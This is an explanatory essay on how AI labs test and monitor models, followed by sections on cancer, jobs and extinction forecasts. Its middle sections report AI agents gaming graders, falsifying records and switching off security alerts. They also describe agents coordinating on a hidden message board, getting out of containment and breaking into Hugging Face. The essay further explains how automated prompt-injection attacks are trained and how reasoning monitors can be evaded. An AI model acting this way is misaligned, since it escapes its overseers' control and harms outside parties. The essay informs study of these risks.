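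The models' success depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Presumably a warning in a file can look like something an attacker planted, so a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions may ignore the warning too. Infobae notes that the researchers could match tests to real cases only roughly. Still, the study is reassuring about these models and raises doubts about the test, which made them look much worse than they are. A test that models misread in another way could just as easily make them look better than they are.

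### Red-teaming, Ceron Uribe's own field

Red-teamers, who attack a model to make it fail, find rare failures much faster than they would by waiting for them to turn up. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do 44 harmful things, and about one attempt in 29 succeeded.

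Models' safety rules have become harder to get round since then. In December 2025 the British government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way round them, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. But the testers could still get round the protections of every system they tested.

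Ceron Uribe works on automating the search. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a July paper that he co-wrote, describe a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model will obey them. GPT-Red learned by playing against "defender" models, over and over. Each round works like this:

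1. The defender gets an ordinary task, such as answering a question with a web search. The attacker may change one piece of outside content that the defender will read.
2. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks throw out any attack that a real outsider could not have carried out, and the attacker earns nothing for it.
4. The defender does the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one if it ignores the attack and finishes the job.
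5. Training adjusts both models towards whatever earned rewards.

As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. Against one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of tricks, so the researchers trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. They used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the same stage of training its main models, which made this the largest safety training run anyone had published.

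GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also beat human red-teamers in scenarios from a 2025 contest, and it got the AI that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to sell an expensive item for 50 cents. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded, and none of the contest's human-written attacks did.

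GPT-5.6 did less well against attacks unlike those in its training. Wallace and colleagues had held back GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task, including complex programming, from training. On these, GPT-5.6's average resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These figures are a poor guide to how often the model would fail in ordinary use, because the held-back attacks were unusually strong and some test cases were flawed. But they suggest that a model can become very good at resisting familiar attacks and still be fairly vulnerable to new ones.

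The paper calls robustness "far from solved" and acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't. GPT-Red also started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so it may share blind spots with the models it attacks. The method is still good evidence against taking "blindfolded" literally, because OpenAI can use it to find thousands of weaknesses and repair many of them before release. It works best when researchers already know what kind of failure they are looking for.

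### Why models chase scores

Training can produce bad behaviour, as when a model learns to get high scores from its graders instead of doing the task. The grader is often a program, such as one that checks whether the model's code passes a set of tests, and it can't distinguish good work from work that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

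Suppose honest work passes with probability *h*, an undetected cheat passes with probability *c*, and the scorer detects a cheat with probability *q*. Cheating scores higher on average whenever *c* × (1 − *q*) is greater than *h*. If *h* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.9, the scorer must catch more than two-thirds of cheats for honest work to score higher. If the task is impossible, *h* is zero, so cheating scores higher unless the scorer catches every cheat.

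Better detection helps, but penalising detected cheats during training also favours cheats that go undetected. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, that models may learn in this way to hide their cheating from monitors. He described the problem as mainly theoretical until recently.

Labs and outsiders can at least measure cheating. AISI ran several models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and every model sometimes broke the rules to reach its goal. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With that many runs, differences of this size could easily be chance, so the figures don't show OpenAI's models improving or getting worse. When asked afterwards, most of the models did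 not admit to doing anything wrong. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its detection software probably missed some cheating.

Gray Swan found much larger differences in December 2026, when it launched a public tracker of its safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports cheating rates across 25 scenarios, ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places.

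CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October, gives higher rates. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%. Although the rates differ, the ranking of companies is mostly the same on both tests. This suggests that the tests measure a real tendency to cheat, and that a lab's training strongly affects it.

A low rate on one test doesn't mean a model is safe in other ways. Gray Swan also measured how often prompt injection succeeded against models within 15 attempts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, although another Google model had the worst cheating rate. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the tracker's 17 tests, but the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a flattering result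 for the company.

### Reading what a model writes

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People who read this reasoning can spot a bad intention before the model acts on it. They can also tell an honest mistake from a deliberate shortcut, which they can't do from a test score. In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, researchers from several rival labs, recommended this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They called it a unique opportunity for safety, though an imperfect one that would let some misbehaviour through. They also warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

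On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that announcement, that some were declining faster than they had expected.

One reason is that stronger models can do more without writing anything down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The earlier models had solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. A plan simple enough to work out silently need not appear in a model's visible reasoning, and the range of such plans is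 growing.

The Russian business site Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's researchers traced part of the decline to how the company designs and trains its models and to its efforts to save computing power. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but can cost more to run, so companies that are matching each other's price cuts within days have a strong reason to choose the larger one.

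Models are also gaining more control over their written reasoning. OpenAI's March 2026 study, *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, found that frontier models were poor at following instructions about their own reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning can't easily use it to mislead. But by September GPT-6 Astra was far better at following such instructions than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model's visible reasoning had become less reliable as evidence.

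The same system card describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks in which Astra produced about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depend partly on visible reasoning, some of the drop could be because less of Astra's reasoning is visible.

This evidence does not show that models routinely conceal their intentions. AISI explicitly asked models to control their reasoning, and did not measure how often they do so unprompted. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, although it sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own.

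### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could make up for some of this, because it doesn't rely on what a model writes. At every step, a model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect activations from examples of, say, honest and dishonest answers, and train a small program called a probe to tell them apart. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and flags the answer if the total is high enough.

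Probes use little compute and are fast enough to run all the time, but each one can detect only what its training examples illustrate. If researchers trained a probe on lies they told a model to tell, the probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie, and would then miss a model that lied without instructions. Other techniques don't need such examples. Researchers use them to look for the concepts a model is using, but they still have to work out what each concept means and can't show that they have found them all.

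AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a May 2026 report based partly on 25 interviews with experts, describes how such methods might stop working as models improve. For now, interpretability is more useful for recognising known problems than for finding unknown ones.

### Watching models at work

The last method is to monitor models while they work, inside the lab and with customers. Usually a second AI model reads the first one's actions, reasoning or both, and stops it or alerts a person if something looks wrong. This avoids the problem of artificial tests, because the tasks are real. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

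Scale makes monitoring difficult. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In ten million actions, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 harmful ones but also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. If a second, equally accurate monitor that made different mistakes checked every alert, about half of the alerts it confirmed would be real. This is why labs arrange monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes, passes suspicious cases to AI reviewers and ends with human review.

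The layers work less well if the monitors miss the same problems, which is likely when they are closely related to the model they monitor. The staff at the final layer see mostly AI-written summaries. If those summaries describe the model's behavior too favorably, staff may dismiss a real alarm.

Monitoring also detects harmful behaviour only once it has started. That is fine if the monitor can stop the action in time or the damage is easy to repair.

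### What OpenAI saw in July

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, tested most of these methods at once. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which AI agents have to break into practice software by using a particular flaw. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up themselves, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

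The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents | No known alert |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed both |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a server that OpenAI used to supply them with software | Security staff investigated and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages |
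| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | No known alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | No known alert |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | No known link to OpenAI's agents |
| 19 July | Agents took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | A security alert started an investigation |
| 20 July | The investigation continued | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

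OpenAI's security alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the break-in began. One of the company's teams had already seen signs of both problems in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise that there was a message board or why it mattered.

OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' visible reasoning in these tests, although it did so in much of its training and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. The company says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after improving its monitoring with this incident in mind, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next unexpected incident.

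The visible reasoning later showed METR that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, more than to steal answers. Many had already worked out the answer to their task but believed that a grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the agents gained nothing by the attack. It would have been hard to guess any of this from the scores or server records alone.

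The case also fits the arithmetic of score-chasing. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible and found that complex forms of cheating had become more common and that training had then reinforced them. Nobody had noticed this at the time. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, so that honesty can earn a reward even when *h* is zero.

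About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had just trained to resist planted instructions. That training may not have prepared it for requests from fellow agents, since some agents dropped their objections when another told them to go ahead. Others recognised the attack as wrong and refused to join. OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT reduced its models' tendency to break into its systems during this test more than a hundredfold. Customers therefore faced much less risk than the incident alone would suggest, but the lab's own researchers were working with the more dangerous version.

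METR's own view was limited. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. They could not question the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had shut off access to it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

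Some commenters on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that METR had been too restricted to be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates and could remove non-public information, and METR could not look into whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another LessWrong post, adds that OpenAI's technical report contains almost none of the models' reasoning, though the company's shorter account quotes a good deal of it. These complaints are reasonable, but OpenAI did twice invite METR back to look at more data after METR had pointed out gaps.

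Since then OpenAI has made reasoning monitors mandatory in training and tests that give its stronger models access to tools. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching more closely which tools its agents use and how. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

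### Blindfolded or partly sighted?

"Partly sighted" fits the evidence better than "blindfolded". A blindfolded lab could not have cut a model's cheating rate to 0.8%, or warned in a system card that the model's reasoning had become harder to trust. OpenAI's more recent audits, in which AI agents look for faults in its models, have found the models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way and inventing records. In an earlier case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent took this to include security alerts and switched them off. OpenAI found out about this, though it is hard to imagine anyone writing a test for it in advance.

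Other labs have similar problems and can see at least some of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents that got out of isolated test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. METR wants companies to log such cases systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones. Most public information about safety still comes from the developers, so outsiders can't tell how many incidents the labs have noticed but not disclosed.

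Ceron Uribe's word "blindfolded" does describe the labs' view of rare failures and of failures nobody has thought to look for. It may become more accurate, because visible reasoning, which was the most useful evidence for explaining the July attack, is becoming less informative as models improve. If interpretability doesn't improve quickly enough to replace it, a lab could have better test scores than today and still understand less about why its models behave as they do.

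At OpenAI, some people saw the message board and others failed to grasp what it meant, so "blindfolded" is a poor description of what went wrong there. Better instruments would not have been enough without someone who had the time and authority to follow up on what the first team had seen. OpenAI had about six weeks between that first sighting in late May and the break-in, during which it also prepared and launched GPT-5.6. Nothing published shows that the launch distracted anyone, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing why its staff did not respond sooner.

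## Is it anybody's guess whether AI brings cures, lost jobs or death?

Ceron Uribe thinks nobody can say which of three outcomes AI will bring: cures, lost jobs or death. Even a lab that understood its models perfectly could be wrong about this, because the outcome also depends on what doctors, employers, governments and rivals do.

### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds can be calculated, from uncertainty, where the odds can't be calculated either. A roulette player faces risk, while an investor in an entirely new kind of business faces uncertainty. Insurers can price fire cover from the records of millions of houses, but nobody has similar records of civilisations that built AI more capable than themselves.

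Even if AI's effects are "anybody's guess", some guesses can be better than others. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two in three, so nobody can give the exact odds, but anyone who says 90% is wrong. Evidence about AI can narrow the range of possible odds in the same way without producing a single number. It narrows the range much further for cancer cures over the next few years than for extinction.

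The three outcomes can also happen together, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%. A person could give a 60% chance to a cure for cancer, 40% to the end of paid work and 20% to extinction without contradicting herself. The outcomes may even make one another more likely. An AI that could do all the research needed for a cure could probably do most other jobs, and it might be good enough at biology to design a virus. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 68% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of that 68% still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

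### Cancer

The best trial evidence concerns screening for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Half had ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the others, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the rest.

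Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the ordinary method, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, radiologists using AI also had 44% less reading to do.

This benefits patients, but finding a cancer is different from curing it. Suppose a woman has a tumour that will kill her at 70 whatever doctors do. If they find it when she is 67, she lives three years after the diagnosis. If AI helps them find it when she is 65, she lives five years after the diagnosis but still dies at 70. Screening saves lives only when earlier treatment works better, and the Swedish trial was not designed to measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers may also have been growing too slowly to ever harm anyone.

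AI can help treat cancer by proposing molecules that might block a protein a tumour needs. The most advanced cancer drugs from companies that work this way have reached phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval. In 2025 Relay Therapeutics began a phase 3 trial of RLY-2608, a breast cancer drug. It designed the drug using laboratory work as well as simulations of a protein's movements, so "AI-designed" is a loose label. The same year Schrödinger, another company that designs drugs by computer, abandoned a leukaemia drug after two deaths that the drug may have contributed to. By the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a cancer drug designed mainly by AI, and a trial that began that year was unlikely to lead to an approval before 2027.

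In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs, across all diseases, got through phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That was well above the industry's usual rate. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, which is typical for the industry. The sample was small, but the pattern makes sense. AI seems to be good at producing molecules that the body tolerates, but there isn't yet evidence that it is better at choosing which protein to target.

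Even a well-designed drug can fail because the cells in a tumour vary. A tumour a centimetre across can contain a billion cells. If one cell in ten million has a mutation that protects it, about 100 cells survive the drug and can grow back. Two drugs that work in unrelated ways would both fail in only about one cell in 100 trillion, so the combination might clear the tumour. But the patient has to tolerate both drugs, and a cancer that has spread can have far more cells and mutations. Cancer is also hundreds of different diseases, so one cure is unlikely to work for all of them.

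Dario Amodei made the optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and could eliminate most cancer. He noted that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace, a 95% reduction would take about 148 years. If AI raised the yearly fall to 20%, it would take about 13 years.

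That isn't absurd, but AI's recent successes in mathematics are weak evidence for it. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but a trial that measures five-year survival has to follow patients for five years. Better simulations might let researchers run fewer trials, and regulators could approve drugs on earlier signs of success. Still, one can safely rule out a general cure for cancer in 2027, though "anybody's guess" is much more accurate for the 2040s.

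### Jobs

Call centres should be among the first places to lose jobs to chatbots, since the work is mostly conversation. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. At that rate, employment would take about 35 years to halve. The decline could well speed up as chatbots improve, but even call-centre work is a long way from disappearing.

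AI can also hurt workers without leaving them unemployed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The effects also differ between countries. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (November 2026), the Philippine industry association says its call centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

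If machines were replacing workers across the American economy, each remaining hour of work should produce much more. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% in a year, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the previous two years. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double. This is ordinary growth for a rich country and doesn't suggest that AI is about to replace most office workers.

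Labour's share of income looks more worrying. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. However, the share had been slowly falling for decades before people used chatbots. It can also fall without anybody losing a job. If workers earn 50 out of a total income of 100 and profits then rise by 2, their share drops to 49%, although their pay is the same.

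In November, Hanania argued in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that AI's abilities had advanced rapidly, as forecast, but without the predicted upheaval. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asked. It's a good question, but companies may need more time. A firm that buys an AI agent this year still has to reorganise its work, settle who is liable for mistakes and wait for its old contracts to run out.

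For every job to disappear, machines would have to do every task for less than a person would accept. Being better at the task isn't enough; people still play chess professionally even though computers play it better. Suppose an AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents. A human bookkeeper could charge no more than about 50 cents an hour, and most would quit. But if computing power is scarce and the same chips could earn $100 an hour designing drugs, the bookkeeper can still find customers. So AI could replace every job only if it were capable enough and computing power were abundant.

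Replacing the world's workers would also require robots. There are about 3.6 billion workers. If half of them do jobs that require hands, and replacing each one takes a $20,000 robot, the robots would cost $36 trillion, or roughly a third of what the world produces in a year. Industry could conceivably build that many over ten or twenty years, but people would notice. People would also have to accept machines as judges, priests and nannies. And since half of American income now comes from pay, everyone who doesn't own shares or land would need another source of income, probably the state.

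Researchers' forecasts about AI are inconsistent. In a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The 56-year gap must therefore come largely from how people respond to the two questions, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, lists this sensitivity to wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

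The present situation is therefore far from "losing every job", and there would be some warning before that happened. How many jobs AI will eventually take is much less certain, because the evidence comes from the first few years of adoption, when the models were weaker than today's.

### What AI researchers expect

The broadest evidence of what researchers think about extinction comes from the same survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,052 of them (about 10%) replied. It then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

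The respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts also asked two similar versions of the question, one with a limit of a hundred years. The three versions together received 1,489 answers, with a mean of 18.2%. The probability was at least 10% in 51% of these answers and at least 25% in 26% of them.

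The mean and median can differ this much because a few high answers pull up the mean. If five researchers answer 1, 5, 10, 24 and 50%, the median is the middle answer, 10%, and the mean is 18%. If the highest answer were 90% instead of 50%, the mean would rise to 26% but the median would still be 10%.

Suppose that in the real survey, the answers below 10% averaged 3% and those between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. The remaining quarter would have to average about 52%. So the mean doesn't describe a typical researcher. It may combine the answers of a large group who think extinction or something like it is unlikely with those of a smaller group who think it is about as likely as not.

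Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that half of the respondents answered a question about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

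The low response rate is a more serious problem, because worried researchers may have been keener to reply. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and in 2023 only around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering. That year, respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to treat the figure as expert judgment. Both groups may have done little more than pick a round number that seemed suitably small.

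*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a March 2026 study of an audience at Harvard, shows how much difference selection can make. Before the event, audience members put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. In 2023, researchers had answered a very similar question with a mean of 16.2%. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a representative sample, and neither are the speakers Palisade found through its own contacts.

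Respondents answered the survey in December 2024, before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up. If they answered again now, their estimates might well be higher. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies publish less than they used to.

### Extinction and takeover

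Geoffrey Irving put the odds of human extinction at about even, comparing them to a coin toss. Christiano, who delivered the Hinton Lectures in November, made the same comparison for an AI takeover. He uses that term for a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people would quite likely die during a takeover or soon afterwards, but he counts it as a takeover even if everyone survives, since people would have lost control of their future.

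Christiano's coin flip is also conditional on developers building AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the real risk is much lower, though he calls it exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked him about the coming year, and Christiano put the risk of a takeover closer to 10% than to 1%. Reports of Irving's remark mention no condition or deadline, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree.

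Christiano's own estimates in 2023 depended heavily on this distinction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his estimates for the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in some way. More than half of the probability he gave to a bad future was therefore for outcomes in which most people survive.

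"Catastrophe" can mean something milder still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. Its examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be horrific, but that is about one person in 8,300 worldwide. A computer worm could conceivably cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone.

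The table lists these estimates and one from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which Scripps News reported in September in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*.

| Source | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None in the general question | Median 10%, mean 18% |
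| Irving | Extinction | None reported | About 50% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | If AI is built as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Death of most humans | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |

Neel Nanda's figure of at least 10% also concerns extinction. Newspapers tend to report all of these numbers as the chance that AI will destroy humanity, so experts sometimes seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. This also hides real disagreement, because someone who gives 10% for the next year is far more alarmed than someone who gives 10% for all time.

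Near-term warnings like Christiano's are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the community expect the most extreme dangers in a few years, not a few months. It also describes the community as small and closely connected. Christiano and METR's Ajeya Cotra, two of its most quoted members, are married to each other, so their estimates are hardly independent.

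### Are some guesses better than others?

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have a track record. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

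A 2025 survey asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance and another quarter only 30%. OpenAI announced such a solution about a year later, in September 2026. A single success can't prove that 81% was the right estimate, but many experts had doubted it would happen even by 2040.

Some forecasters clearly knew more than others about how fast models would improve, which is evidence against the strongest reading of "anybody's guess". But as Hanania's complaint suggests, people who predict test scores well may still be bad at predicting what happens to society.

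Estimates of extinction are much harder to check. Suppose one person puts the risk of a takeover at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and you start out thinking each equally likely to be right. After five years without a takeover, you should still give the pessimist a 37% chance of being right. You could learn more from the developments that are supposed to precede a takeover. Christiano told Patel that there was roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. If several years pass without it, his view that progress is fast will look much weaker, well before anyone can say whether he was right about takeover.

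### The case against extinction

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are not. She told Scripps News that this requirement separates science from religious argument. Her objection works well against a "10%" given without a mechanism, but less well against Christiano, who describes the steps that would lead to a takeover, some of which people can look for.

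The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the objection further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a trustworthy probability needs either past cases to count or a well-tested theory to calculate from. Insurers have past cases, and astronomers who track asteroids have both. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as only feelings expressed as percentages.

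Some of the people who give the numbers accept most of this. Christiano said in his first lecture that there is no quantitative model or class of similar events to consult, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, though he added that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. The two sides still disagree about whether a government should act on informed opinion when there is no proper method for estimating the risk.

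Narayanan and Kapoor make their fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, a new AI ability has to become a product, and then organisations have to learn to use it, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish an AI's capabilities from the power that people give it. A system that misread instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of large ones. Its owners can also limit its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it down.

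In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to have large effects, spread over decades, with people still in control. The evidence on jobs and cancer fits this view better than it fits predictions of imminent upheaval. Hospitals have adopted AI one trial at a time, and employers have not rushed to lay off their call centre staff.

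Slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects lives, though. An AI can take a bookkeeper's job only if somebody decides to use it, but a system that breaks into computers can harm people who never chose to use it. In July OpenAI's agents obtained access that nobody had given them, even though the company had unusually good reasons to keep them contained. This weakens the claim that people can simply choose how much power AI has, but doesn't refute it, because the agents were mostly focused on how a test scored them, and OpenAI did regain control. Narayanan and Kapoor can also argue that companies will tighten their defences after such incidents, as airlines did after crashes, but that argument depends on the early failures being small enough to survive.

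Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts the most popular account of how AI could kill everyone, which is through a deadly virus. He told Scripps News that making one requires getting the sequence, temperature, order and environment right, and that one mistake ruins it. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. The slow progress of AI-designed cancer drugs is therefore some evidence that a plague made with AI is not imminent.

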